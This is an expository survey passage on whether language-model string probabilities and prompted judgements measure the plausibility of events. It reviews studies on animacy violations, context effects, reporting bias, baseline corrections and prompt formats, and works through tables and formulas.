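A model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still give scores that are useless for judging a sentence on its own. Kauf and colleagues put the model scores on the same scale as the human ratings and compared the two sentences in each pair. When a person and an object swapped roles, the model scores differed by 0.19 on average and the human ratings by 0.78. When two people swapped roles, the average differences were 0.06 and 0.38. The model scores of plausible and implausible sentences overlapped so much that no cutoff would separate them well.

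The scores depended mostly on the words. If one version of a pair scored high, the other usually did too, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 depending on the model and the type of pair. The corresponding correlations in the human ratings were slightly negative.

The formula for string probability from Hu and colleagues helps to explain why pairs work when single scores do not. If two sentences are both grammatical and errors are rare, the parts of the formula that concern grammar nearly cancel, which leaves

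log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂).

The difference in score then reflects how likely people are to express each message. But a "message" in this framework includes the choice of wording, so a sentence about an instructor purchasing a computer and one about a teacher buying a laptop have separate probabilities. The researchers predicted from this framework that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap heavily outside matched pairs, and they confirmed this with 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The scores from Kauf and colleagues show a similar overlap between plausible and implausible sentences.

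Kauf and colleagues also tested how well the scores carry over to different wording. The models' scores for active and passive versions of the same sentence correlated at 0.79 to 0.93, close to the human figure of 0.96. For sentences with similar meanings, such as the ones about the laptop and the computer, the correlation was only 0.27 for BERT and 0.56 for the best models, compared with 0.90 for people.

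The low correlations show that the raw score changes with the wording, but they don't measure how often rewording would change which statement scores higher. A model might score the human buyer higher in both wordings and still show a weak correlation, because "purchased" and "bought" are not equally common.

The researchers examined the models' internal activity to find out whether it distinguished plausible from implausible sentences more clearly than the scores did. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. In late layers, the classifiers distinguished ordinary sentences from animacy violations as well as a classifier trained on human ratings did. They generally did worse on the pairs involving two people. A classifier trained only on animacy violations also lost accuracy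 when tested on those pairs, so part of what it had learned was specific to lifeless subjects. Classifiers trained on active sentences did much worse on passive ones, but training on both kinds fixed this.

### One score for all four categories

Those pairs do not include events like chilling a drink using fire, which break a law of nature but no rule about who can act. To cover all four categories, Hu and colleagues scored the 70 items from *Shades of Zero*. They measured the surprisal of each ending given its beginning, averaged over tokens. They added an ungrammatical ending as a baseline, such as "chilling a drink using onto".

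They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In all five models, average surprisal was lowest for probable endings and rose through improbable, impossible, inconceivable and ungrammatical ones. Each increase remained significant after they accounted for how often the endings occur in text, and surprisal mostly followed the same order within single items.

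GPT-2 separated probable from improbable endings clearly, even though it struggled with the sentences about nannies and boys. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because facts about physical objects depend less on context. An actor may win several kinds of battle, while few situations call for chilling a drink with snow. The two studies also report different measures, and category averages can differ clearly even if a model gets many individual pairs wrong.

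#### What counting words can and cannot do

If the models had only memorised which words follow which, a large table of counts should give the same result. The researchers tested this with infini-gram, a program that estimates probabilities by counting word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. To score "fire" after "chilling a drink using", it finds the longest run of words leading up to "fire" that occurs in the corpus, then counts how often "fire" follows it. It adds 0.1 to every count to avoid probabilities of zero.

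The averages from this program fell in the expected order, but the differences between the four categories were not significant. Only the ungrammatical endings stood out. One reason is that if neither "fire" nor "yesterday" ever follows the matching words, the program gives both the same probability. More text would help only if it contained the right phrases. A neural network can apply what it has learned from similar phrases, such as those about cooling soup or melting ice.

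The failure of exact counts does not rule out looser associations between words. A model might favour "ice" because "drink" and "ice" often appear near each other, even with other words between them. The parking ticket example from Michaelov and colleagues shows that such associations can cause serious errors.

#### The order in which the differences appear

To see when each distinction appears, Hu and colleagues scored ten publicly released versions of OLMo-7B, an open model, saved during training. The first was saved after 2 billion tokens and the last after 2 trillion. OLMo-7B was trained on the same collection of text that infini-gram counts. The ungrammatical endings separated from the rest first. The gap between improbable and impossible endings appeared later than the gaps between probable and improbable endings and between impossible and inconceivable ones.

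Lepori and colleagues found that the distinction between improbable and impossible events also emerges last in models' internal activity. Young children find it difficult too, and often say that unusual events cannot happen. Hu and colleagues warn against treating a model's training as a copy of child development, but they drew a testable prediction from the comparison, that children should tell impossible from inconceivable events before they reliably tell improbable from impossible ones.

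#### Sentence probability is not event probability

The models gave clearly different surprisals to impossible and inconceivable endings, the two lowest categories, although people had rated the two kinds of event as almost equally unlikely. The models' scores also varied widely within each category. Overall, surprisal still strongly predicted human ratings, but mainly because it separated possible events from the rest.

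In the invented example above, "fire" has a surprisal of 10 bits and "yesterday" a total of 15. The 5-bit difference means the model assigns the first ending 32 times the probability of the second. Neither event ever happens, so the difference must come from how people use words.

People write about many things that never happen. After "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", the word "dragon" is highly probable, although dragons do not exist. Fantasy stories, figures of speech and hypothetical examples affect what a model learns to predict. Hu and colleagues could tell their human participants to read every sentence literally, but there is no obvious way to apply that instruction to a string probability.

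Sentence probability can help separate impossible statements from nonsensical ones, which an ordinary likelihood rating cannot do. But it does not estimate how often an event occurs, so a researcher who converted surprisal directly into a forecast would be reporting a fact about text rather than about the event.

### How context changes the score

The tests described so far scored each statement on its own, but a short story can make an odd sentence easy to predict. In a 2006 experiment, Nieuwland and van Berkum had Dutch speakers read stories about unusual characters, including a peanut in love. By the end of that story, "the peanut was in love" produced a smaller N400, a brain response to unexpected words, than "the peanut was salted".

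*Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (2023) tested six Dutch language models on the same materials. With the full stories, two versions of GPT-2 also gave "in love" a higher probability than "salted". In the other four models, the stories removed the ordinary word's usual advantage but did not reverse it. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) found that models show high surprisal when such a character first appears and then adapt quickly, even when the context is short.

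Kauf and colleagues examined this more closely in the second experiment of their 2024 study, using a set of 100 items by Jouravlev and colleagues. One item contains the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail." The sentence is odd on its own or after a sentence about a very cute child, but it makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." For comparison, the item also includes a version about a bird in a pet shop.

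The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each as a base model and an instruction-tuned model. They scored either the key word, here "beak", or the entire sentence. The table shows how often the six models gave the higher probability to the version that should have it.

| Version that should score higher | Compared with | Key word only | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
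| Bird with a beak, no context | Girl with a beak, no context | 90–98% | 90–94% |
| Girl with a beak, after the canary costume | The same sentence, no context | 93–95% | 92–100% |
| Girl with a beak, after the canary costume | The same sentence, after the cute child | 90–99% | 76–84% |

The last row is the strictest test, because both versions have a context and only one context explains the beak. The models passed it easily when scored on the key word, but much less reliably when scored on the whole sentence. Kauf and colleagues attribute this to the words that follow the key word. Once "beak" has appeared, a bright yellow tail is less unexpected whatever came before, and in some cases the models gave it an even higher probability after the unhelpful context.

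The words before "beak" may also contribute, since the context affects how predictable "The girl had a little" is. A similar effect may explain the near-perfect whole-sentence results in the middle row. Any earlier mention of a child makes "The girl" easier to predict, so a context can raise the sentence's score without making the beak more plausible. For both reasons, it is safer to score the word that makes the statement odd.

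A reader can almost predict the odd words from the canary costume. Liu and colleagues also tested vaguer contexts, where the main character was a surprising person or the events took place in a dream. As a further check, they scored the key word and the whole sentence with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Without a context, all four models gave the typical version a higher probability in every item.

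The results varied much more when the researchers checked whether a context made the odd version more probable than it was with no context. A surprising character raised its probability in 77% to 85% of items. A dream did so in 46% to 67% of items when they scored the key word, and in 38% to 63% when they scored the whole sentence. At the low end, the dream lowered the probability of the odd sentence more often than it raised it. Each set had at most 25 items per type of context, so a few items could change these percentages noticeably.

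The difference from the canary result makes sense because a costume points to a small group of words, such as "beak" and "feathers", while a context in which Mary is surprising or dreaming allows almost any word. The model spreads the extra probability over many odd words, so each gains little, and "fork" remains less probable than "shovel" even where the context helps it. A low score for a particular odd word therefore does not show that the model failed to use the context.

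*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) tests the effect of context by pairing two contexts with two target sentences and scoring each target after both contexts. Because the target's wording stays the same, a rare word or an awkward phrase can't determine the result. With the canary item, a researcher could add a target that suits the cute child, such as "The girl had a little nose", and check whether each context raises the probability of the sentence it is supposed to support.

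## Separating plausibility from surface cues

Keeping the target sentence the same removes one source of error, but a sentence's probability still depends on much besides plausibility. A score that measures plausibility should rise when the described event becomes more plausible and barely change when only the wording does. If the score instead reflects how familiar the wording is, it will be high even for familiar wording that describes something absurd. Ordinary sentences rarely show which kind of score a model gives, because writers usually describe likely events in familiar words, so either kind could rank most of these sentences correctly. The more informative test statements describe implausible events in familiar words or plausible events in unfamiliar ones.

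### What else moves a score

For a word w after a context c, the log probability splits into two parts:

log P(w | c) = log P(w) + log [ P(w | c) / P(w) ]

The first part depends only on how common the word is. The second, called pointwise mutual information, is positive when the context makes the word more likely than usual. Suppose "ice" makes up one in 10,000 words of ordinary text and "permafrost" one in ten million. A context that makes each of them a thousand times more likely gives "ice" a probability of 0.1 and "permafrost" a probability of 0.0001. The context supports both words equally, but "ice" still scores a thousand times higher.

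The second part is closer to plausibility, but it also includes association between words. Passages about cars often mention brakes, so the word "car" makes "brake" more likely almost anywhere nearby, even where only a word for a person would make sense. Length also distorts scores, as in the frozen peas example.

Different wordings of one idea also compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". A model's probabilities must add up to one, so whatever it assigns to "PC" is unavailable to "computer". After "To write the essay, Sam switched on the", a model might assign 0.25 to "computer", 0.20 to "PC" and 0.30 to "lamp". The two words for the machine total 0.45, but a test that offers only "computer" and "lamp" as answers would record a preference for the lamp.

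### When possibility and relatedness conflict

Michaelov and colleagues built sentence pairs that set these cues against each other. Most earlier tests had compared an impossible event with a typical one, so a model that preferred typical events would have passed. Their English sentences come from an experiment on human reading, and each has five possible endings. For "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...", the endings are "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" and "stamp". A doctor is the typical discoverer. A patient or a guest could also discover a cure, but medication or a stamp could not. Of these last four endings, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic.

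A model gets a pair right if it assigns the possible sentence a higher probability than the other sentence. The paper reports 154 English pairs for each comparison, 57 Mandarin pairs and 35 base models. However, its appendix lists 40 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and the accuracies there fit 155 English pairs and 58 Mandarin pairs slightly better. The table averages the appendix's English results over all 40 models.

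| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 99% | 95–100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 93% | 86–98% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95% | 87–99% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 75% | 69–79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 78% | 68–85% |
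| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 32% | 17–43% |

The models were somewhat sensitive to whether an ending was possible. When both endings were related to the topic, or neither was, they preferred the possible one about three times in four. In the last row, where relatedness favours the impossible ending, they chose that ending about two times in three. A model that followed relatedness alone would score close to 0% on that row. The best score was 43%, from BLOOM 1.7B, and the worst was 17%, from the newer and larger Gemma 2 9B.

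The same conflict explains why "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" can score higher than the version with "explorer". The beginning of the sentence calls for a word that names a person and relates to cars. "Warden" meets both requirements, "explorer" only the first and "brake" only the second. Training text presumably contains almost no explorers or brakes that issue parking tickets, so a model has to rely on general tendencies. Favouring words that suit the topic helps a model predict text, and in these sentences that tendency usually outweighed the need for a person.

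People also respond to related words that make no sense in context. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment by Metusalem and others in which people read about a visit to an art museum and about waiting in a long "painting" or a long "toothbrush". Neither word makes sense, but readers' brain responses suggested that they anticipated "painting" more. But people can still recognise the result as absurd. In a separate study, people rated the impossible versions of the English sentences clearly less plausible than the possible ones. A sentence probability may therefore resemble a reader's first expectation more than a reader's judgement.

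The Mandarin pairs vary the verb. For example, a student might hang a maths problem on a wall, which is odd but possible, or baffle a maths problem, which is impossible. The 25 models trained on Mandarin scored between 22% and 50% on these pairs. They also did poorly, at 47% to 69%, when the impossible verb was unrelated to the topic, as in restraining a maths problem. BLOOM 1.7B, the best model on the hardest English comparison, was the worst on the Mandarin one.

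#### Separating the cues with a regression

Michaelov and colleagues then estimated how much each cue contributed to the English results. In simplified form, their regression is

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = b₀ + b₁R₊ + b₂R₋ + b₃T₊ + b₄T₋ + b₅F₊ + b₆F₋

where p is the chance that a model ranks a pair correctly, R is a word's relatedness to its context, T its typicality as rated by people, and F its frequency. The plus sign marks the possible ending and the minus sign the impossible one. The full version also allows for differences between models and between sentences.

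Models did better when the possible ending was more related, typical or frequent, and worse when the impossible ending was more so. Removing either frequency term worsened the fit most (χ² of 394 and 303, compared with 127 to 198 for the other four terms), so rare words could explain part of the failure in the last row. But relatedness and typicality still had effects after the researchers accounted for frequency. The typicality effect suggests that the scores reflect something about events as well as words.

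A regression of this kind works only if the cues vary separately. If every plausible ending in a test is also related to its context, no analysis can show which cue the model followed. The relatedness measure, which Michaelov and colleagues took from the original reading experiment, is itself derived from patterns in text, so it may reflect some real knowledge about events.

#### Larger models and longer training

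The researchers also tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with published versions from throughout training. Larger models and longer training helped on most comparisons. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, ranked "doctor" above "medication" in 61% of pairs, and the largest, with 12 billion, did so in 92%. But the smallest ranked "guest" above "medication" in only 30% of pairs, and the largest in only 29%.

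Training lowered this last figure for the largest Pythia model. The model was right in 46% of pairs before training, when its probabilities were essentially random, in 37% after 1,000 training steps, and in 29% after all 143,000. It may have learned which words belong to a topic faster and more firmly than it learned which things can act.

These results cover only one kind of impossible sentence, animacy violations. Some of these sentences could become sensible if they continued, for example if "brake" became "brake inspector", although the full stop at the end makes that reading unlikely. The sets are also small, so sampling error alone gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for an accuracy near 32% on 154 pairs, and about 7 points for an accuracy near 50% on 57 pairs. The tests included no instruction-tuned models and no models close in size to the strongest ones of late 2026.

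Other kinds of impossibility may also give different results. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jones and others that used sentences about filling an old sweater with leaves or water to replace a pillow, with the two words matched for how related they were to the context. BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently favour the leaves, but GPT-3 did on average. A poor score also doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information, since Lepori and colleagues found directions in models' internal activity that still distinguish the sentences in the pairs with a related but impossible ending.

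### Subtracting a baseline

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction for competition between wordings. It reweighs each answer by how likely the answer already was in the general setting of the task:

corrected score = log P(ending | context) − log P(ending | neutral context)

Suppose the model gives "computer" 0.05, "PC" 0.04 and "lamp" 0.20 after the neutral opening "Sam switched on the". Mentioning the essay makes "computer" and "PC" 5 times more likely and "lamp" 1.5 times more likely. The corrected scores are 2.3, 2.3 and 0.6 bits, so "computer" now scores higher than "lamp".

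The correction works here because "computer" gets the same share, k, of the idea's probability in both contexts. P("computer" | context) is k times the probability of the idea in each context, so dividing by the value for the neutral context cancels k. The word's overall frequency largely cancels too. If writers prefer "PC" in one context and "computer" in the other, the shares differ and the correction is only partial.

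The corrected score measures how much a context supports an ending, which is slightly different from how plausible the ending is. An ending that is common in every context therefore gets a low score. For example, people often switch on a lamp to write, but "lamp" scores low because they also switch on lamps for many other reasons. For very rare endings, a small error in the neutral probability can change the score a lot.

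This correction may also fail to rank "explorer" above "brake". A neutral opening such as "It was done by the" corrects for the difference in frequency between the two words, but the word "car" in the full sentence still favours "brake". An opening that keeps the topic and drops the event, such as "The passage mentions a car, a parking ticket and a", would remove much of this association. However, it would also penalise "warden", which is associated with parking tickets because wardens issue them.

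### Crossing contexts and endings

Pairing two contexts with two targets, as *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* does, avoids the search for a neutral context. Target T₁ is plausible only in context C₁, and T₂ only in C₂, so a model that uses the contexts correctly should satisfy

log P(T₁ | C₁) > log P(T₁ | C₂) and log P(T₂ | C₂) > log P(T₂ | C₁).

An invented example shows what this design can reveal. Let C₁ be "The cure was discovered by the" and C₂ "The pain was relieved by the", and suppose a model assigns these surprisals in bits:

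| Context | "guest" | "medication" |
|---|---|---|
| The cure was discovered by the | 12 | 8 |
| The pain was relieved by the | 16 | 4 |

In the first row alone, the model makes the familiar error, assigning "medication" 4 bits less surprisal than "guest". But "guest" is less surprising as a discoverer than as a remedy, and "medication" is less surprising as a remedy than as a discoverer, so the model passes both crossed comparisons. It has learned something about what fits each role, but the simple test misses this because the model assigns "medication" a higher probability in general. The error still matters, because a program that used the model to choose between the two discoverers would choose the medication.

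Crossing removes the effect of the targets' base rates, but associations between a context and a target can remain. "Pain" and "medication" often appear together, so a model could pass half of this test without knowing what relieves what. Some EWoK items avoid this problem by swapping the entities within a context. For example, an item might test the target "Ben is to the right of Ana" after the contexts "Ana is to the left of Ben" and "Ben is to the left of Ana". Both contexts contain the same words, so a model has to use their order. Other items contrast antonyms or add the word "not".

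The researchers tested 20 open-weight models on 4,374 items from 11 domains, ranging from social interactions to spatial relations. Accuracy varied widely between domains and was often well below human accuracy. Domains that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others, but not always for people.

The models' accuracy was also strongly correlated with item length and word frequency, whereas human accuracy was hardly affected by either. Within each domain, models did better on items with common words. Across all items they did worse on them, because the hardest domains used common words. A crossed design therefore still benefits from a regression, but one that omitted domain would have led to the wrong conclusion about frequency.

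EWoK also shows how much the treatment of ties matters. When asked to rate items from 1 to 5, many models gave every item the same number. EWoK's scoring gives such a model 50%, the same as guessing. If ties count as errors, the best model on this task, Llama 3 70B, scores 59% and MPT-7B scores 2%. Measuring probabilities gave better results than either form of questioning in nearly all cases.

#### A shift in how people read a sentence

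*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* also looks at how a preference shifts. It uses Turkish sentences such as one about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. Grammatically, either person could have run away, but fashion models flee reporters more often than bodyguards do. The more plausible choice was the person in the bodyguard's position in 20 of the 40 sentences and the person in the model's position in the other 20. Separate ratings confirmed the difference in plausibility.

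The study analysed the answers of 86 native speakers, after excluding 16 people with extreme response times. The three models scored two continuations, one for each reading. The table shows how often people and models chose the first person.

| | When the first person was more plausible | When the second person was more plausible | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 |
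| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-Turkish | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 70% | 90% | −20 |

None of the shifts in the models' choices was statistically significant. The first two models scored all 40 sentences, probably enough to detect a shift as large as the human one. Qwen3 scored only 20, too few to detect a shift of that size from its choices alone. But the differences between its log probabilities showed a significant effect in the wrong direction.

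This fits the idea that a fixed preference for one sentence structure can outweigh plausibility, but the comparison with humans makes the evidence look stronger than it is. People answered a question about each sentence, while the models scored continuations. The two conditions also used different sentences, so the effects of the continuations' wording do not cancel out as they do in EWoK, which could account for some of the reversal in Qwen3. The study did not include the strongest models that handle Turkish.

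### Bad grammar and odd meaning

Even in a well-matched pair, one string may be less probable than the other for reasons unrelated to plausibility. Linguists are debating a related question about whether probabilities reveal what models know about grammar. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared bad grammar directly with odd meaning. By "impossible language" they mean strings that break the rules of grammar, not descriptions of impossible events.

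They started from 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the endings. "Water cold" breaks English word order, "cold tears" is grammatical but strange, and "cold laptops" is grammatical but hard to make sense of. They reasoned that if probability specifically tracked grammaticality, the word-order errors should stand out with the highest surprisal.

The word-order errors did not stand out in any of the eight models, which ranged from Pythia 1B to 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and OLMo. In all eight, endings like "cold laptops" had higher surprisal than the errors, by 2.3 to 4.7 units on average. The strange but meaningful endings did not differ significantly from the errors in seven models and had higher surprisal in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability is not a reliable proxy for grammaticality, because a sentence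 can be improbable for other reasons.

The framework that Hu and colleagues developed for grammaticality predicts much the same pattern but leads to a different conclusion. If writers make errors at a small rate ε, then approximately

log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(version with one error) ≈ log P(message) + log ε + constant.

An error therefore lowers a sentence's log probability by a roughly fixed amount, while a change of message can lower it by any amount. If the error makes the "cold water" sentence 1,000 times less probable, its log probability falls by about 10 bits. If people express a craving for cold laptops 100,000 times less often than one for cold water, changing the message from water to laptops lowers the log probability by about 17 bits. A grammatical sentence about laptops can then be less probable than an ungrammatical one about water, even in a model that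 handles word order perfectly.

On this view, the fair test of grammar is to compare "cold water" with "water cold", because the intended message stays the same. All eight models passed that test on average. Leivada and colleagues reply that if a test allows only one kind of violation, that violation is bound to explain the difference. Both points are sound. Researchers can use probability as evidence about grammar when they have matched the messages, but they can't tell from a low probability alone what caused it.

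Hu and colleagues had already shown that correcting for frequency does not solve this. One of the corrections they tried, known as SLOR, subtracts each token's overall log frequency and averages over the sentence:

SLOR(s) = (1/n) × Σ [ log P(tᵢ | t₁, ..., tᵢ₋₁) − log P(tᵢ) ]

Across GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, whichever version of the score was used, where 50% would mean no separation. The same models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of matched pairs. The framework predicts this overlap in scores, so it does not imply that there should be a single threshold separating grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, as Leivada and others had demanded.

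In every model Leivada and colleagues tested, the nonsensical endings were more surprising on average than the merely strange ones, as a measure of plausibility would require. However, word association could also explain this difference, because "laptops" is less associated with "glass" than "tears" is. Each condition also contains only one kind of violation. The word-order errors may also have been less surprising than they would be in a purely English model, since Spanish and some other languages put most adjectives after the noun. A test of plausibility should keep every sentence grammatical, so that a grammatical error is not mistaken for an implausible event.

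### Reporting bias survives these controls

Reporting bias, which Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described in 2013, differs from the other problems because it affects what people write about, not just how they word it. The chance that a text mentions an event depends on how often the event happens and on how often people bother to report it. For two events A and B,

log [ mentions of A / mentions of B ] = log [ occurrences of A / occurrences of B ] + log [ reporting rate of A / reporting rate of B ].

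Suppose people dig holes with shovels 1,000 times as often as with forks. If writers mention one shovel hole in 10,000 and one fork hole in 20, text will contain only twice as many shovel holes as fork holes. If they instead mention one fork hole in five, text will contain twice as many fork holes as shovel holes. A model that predicts this text perfectly will then wrongly rank digging with a fork as more likely than digging with a shovel.

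Matching the words, correcting for frequency and adding relatedness to a regression do not remove the bias in what writers choose to report. Crossing contexts can cancel an event's reporting rate only if that rate is the same in both contexts, and writers often mention an event because it is unusual in its setting. A larger sample of the same kind of text would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. Human ratings or counts of real events can expose the bias because they do not depend on what writers choose to mention.

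## Asking the model for a judgement

Asking a model directly how plausible a statement is avoids some of these problems. Ratings, unlike the probabilities of all possible endings, need not add up to one, so a model can rate "computer" and "PC" equally high. The length and rarity of an ending should not affect the rating. The question can also be about the world instead of text.

Asking is also the only practical option for many widely used models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Two days before the paper's acceptance at a conference, OpenAI also stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

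### What each format demands

There are four common ways to ask, and each requires something besides knowledge of the world.

| Format | Example | What else the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which is more plausible, sentence 1 or sentence 2? | Ignore the order of the sentences |
| Yes or no | Is this sentence plausible? | Decide how plausible is plausible enough |
| Rating | How plausible is this sentence, from 1 to 7? | Use the numbers consistently and avoid ties |
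| Stated probability | How likely is this, from 0 to 100? | Work out which event the number refers to |

When asking a model for a probability, it is easy to forget to specify exactly which event is meant. The chance that a particular nanny is tutoring a boy right now is small, while the chance that some nanny does so this year is close to 100%. If the question is unclear about which is meant, a model could reasonably give either number. Calibration is how well such numbers match how often the events happen.

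People judge consistently whether they give ratings or make choices. In a pilot study for *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, their ratings correlated at 0.96 with their choices. Models seem to do much worse when the format changes, since many of them gave identical ratings in the main study.

Researchers also have to decide how to read the answer. If they have access to token probabilities, they can compare the probabilities of the possible answers instead of waiting for the model to write one:

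share of "Yes" = P("Yes") / [ P("Yes") + P("No") ]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the share for "Yes" is 0.75, although the model would most likely have begun its answer with another word. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) used this method for ordinary models in a test of whether an animal fits a series of questions and answers. For reasoning models, it used probabilities that the models stated in words. When a model did not answer in the required format, the researchers recorded 0.5 for each option. This happened less than once in 1,000 times, but in a test with many such failures, the rule would make the model look undecided.

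### Five scores for one model

Kauf and colleagues compared asking models for a judgement with measuring sentence probability in the first experiment of their 2024 study. They used the EventsAdapt and DTFit pairs and the same six Mistral, Falcon and MPT models as in the canary experiment.

Sentence probability gave similar results for all six models. The plausible sentence got the higher probability in 93% to 97% of pairs with an animacy violation, 91% to 93% of pairs that differ in one noun, and 71% to 82% of pairs in which two people swap roles. Instruction tuning rarely helped, and it lowered Mistral's accuracy on the role-swap pairs from 82% to 73%.

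Asking the models for a judgement was far less reliable. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the four prompts. Mistral's results varied widely, as the table shows for the pairs with two people.

| Method | Random guessing | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Choice between the two sentences | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Yes or no, with definitions of "plausible" and "implausible" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
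| Rating from 1 to 7 | 43% | 46% | 61% |
| Yes or no, without definitions | 25% | 14% | 46% |

The scores in different rows are not directly comparable because their chance levels differ. For the yes-or-no question without definitions, a model had to accept the plausible sentence and reject the other one. Random answers would do this for only one pair in four, so the tuned model's 46% is well above chance. For ratings, Kauf and colleagues give the chance level as 50%, but random ratings would tie in one pair out of seven. Since a tie does not put the plausible sentence ahead, random ratings would rank only 43% of pairs correctly.

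A researcher who used only the choice prompt would have concluded that tuned Mistral judges these events better than its sentence probabilities suggest, but the definitions prompt alone would have made it seem unable to judge them at all. Kauf and colleagues also replaced "plausible" with "makes sense" and "likely", but the overall pattern stayed the same.

### Knowing something and reporting it

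In 2023, Hu and Levy found a gap between measuring a model's word probabilities directly and asking the model for a judgement. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. One of their examples begins "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can measure whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model's answers reflected its predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

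Direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model, in tests of word prediction, grammar and plausibility. The model's answers correlated more weakly with the direct measurements as the tasks became less like predicting the next word. There were a few exceptions. In one, which foreshadowed later results, the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well with one of the prompts in the plausibility test, which used the DTFit pairs.

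Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They compare the gap between what a model knows and what it answers to linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that this distinction does not apply to language models, because people can correct a slip if given more time, while extra time does not change a model's output. Hu and Levy reply that models often do correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or when they write out their reasoning first. A model's internal states can also reflect flaws in a story that its answers do not mention.

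In a test of plausibility, however, a model's answer can be more accurate than its probabilities, so a mismatch between the two does not always mean that the model has failed to report what it knows. The model's probabilities are by definition the right answer for next-word prediction, but they are only another imperfect measure of plausibility. If a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence about dying than to one about breathing, but says when asked that breathing is more common, its answer is the more accurate measure. Hu and Levy's prompts could not show this, because they asked which word was likely to come next instead of which event was likely to happen.

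### Larger models do better when asked

Most of these models are small by current standards. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The test covered grammar, not plausibility, and used 1,048 pairs of sentences and eight wordings of the question. For questions that offered a choice, the researchers presented sentences A and B in both orders and averaged the results:

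preference for A = ½ × { log [ P("1") / P("2") ] with A first + log [ P("2") / P("1") ] with B first }

Suppose a model answers "1" with probability 0.8 when A comes first and with probability 0.6 when B comes first. The log odds in favour of A are 2 bits in the first order and −0.58 bits in the second, which average to a preference of 0.71 bits for A. Testing only the second order would have shown a preference for B, caused by the model's tendency to answer "1".

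Comparing sentence probabilities was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, but asking the model for a judgement was more accurate from 70 billion upwards. So the advantage that Hu and Levy reported for sentence probability does not hold for all models, at least for grammar.

Even so, the two methods often disagreed about individual sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25:

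kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both methods were right on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance. A kappa of 0.25 would then mean that they agreed on 86.5% and shared only about a third of their errors. Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers matched its own sentence probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. Asking a model for a judgement is therefore better treated as a separate measurement than as a way to read its probabilities.

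In EWoK, asking did worse even for models with 70 billion parameters, which seems to contradict the result for large models. But to give people and models identical prompts, EWoK left out instruction-tuned models that need special formatting, and this excluded many models built to answer questions. EWoK also notes that better prompts or written reasoning might have improved the answers.

#### Reasoning before answering

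Reasoning can reveal effects of context that don't show up in sentence probabilities. In Liu and colleagues' experiment about Mary and the fork, GPT-5 and two Qwen models reasoned about how expected a word was, then scored it from 0 to 100. The researchers collected several scores with and without the context and measured how far the context shifted the whole distribution of scores. If the scores for "fork" were 10, 15 and 20 without the context and 60, 65 and 70 with it, the shift would be 50 points.

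When the context described Mary as surprising, these scores shifted in favour of "fork" over "shovel", whereas word probabilities had not. The scores probably shifted because a high score for "fork" does not lower the score for "spoon" or any other odd tool.

The models often missed a subtler cue, the opening "What she was digging the hole with was", which leads human readers to expect something newsworthy. In 99% of the reasoning summaries for sentences that begin this way, the models identified no cue pointing to a surprise, and in 88% they concluded that the odd word did not fit. Reasoning summaries may not show how a model reached its answer, but here they agree with the scores.

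### Grading plausibility in four steps

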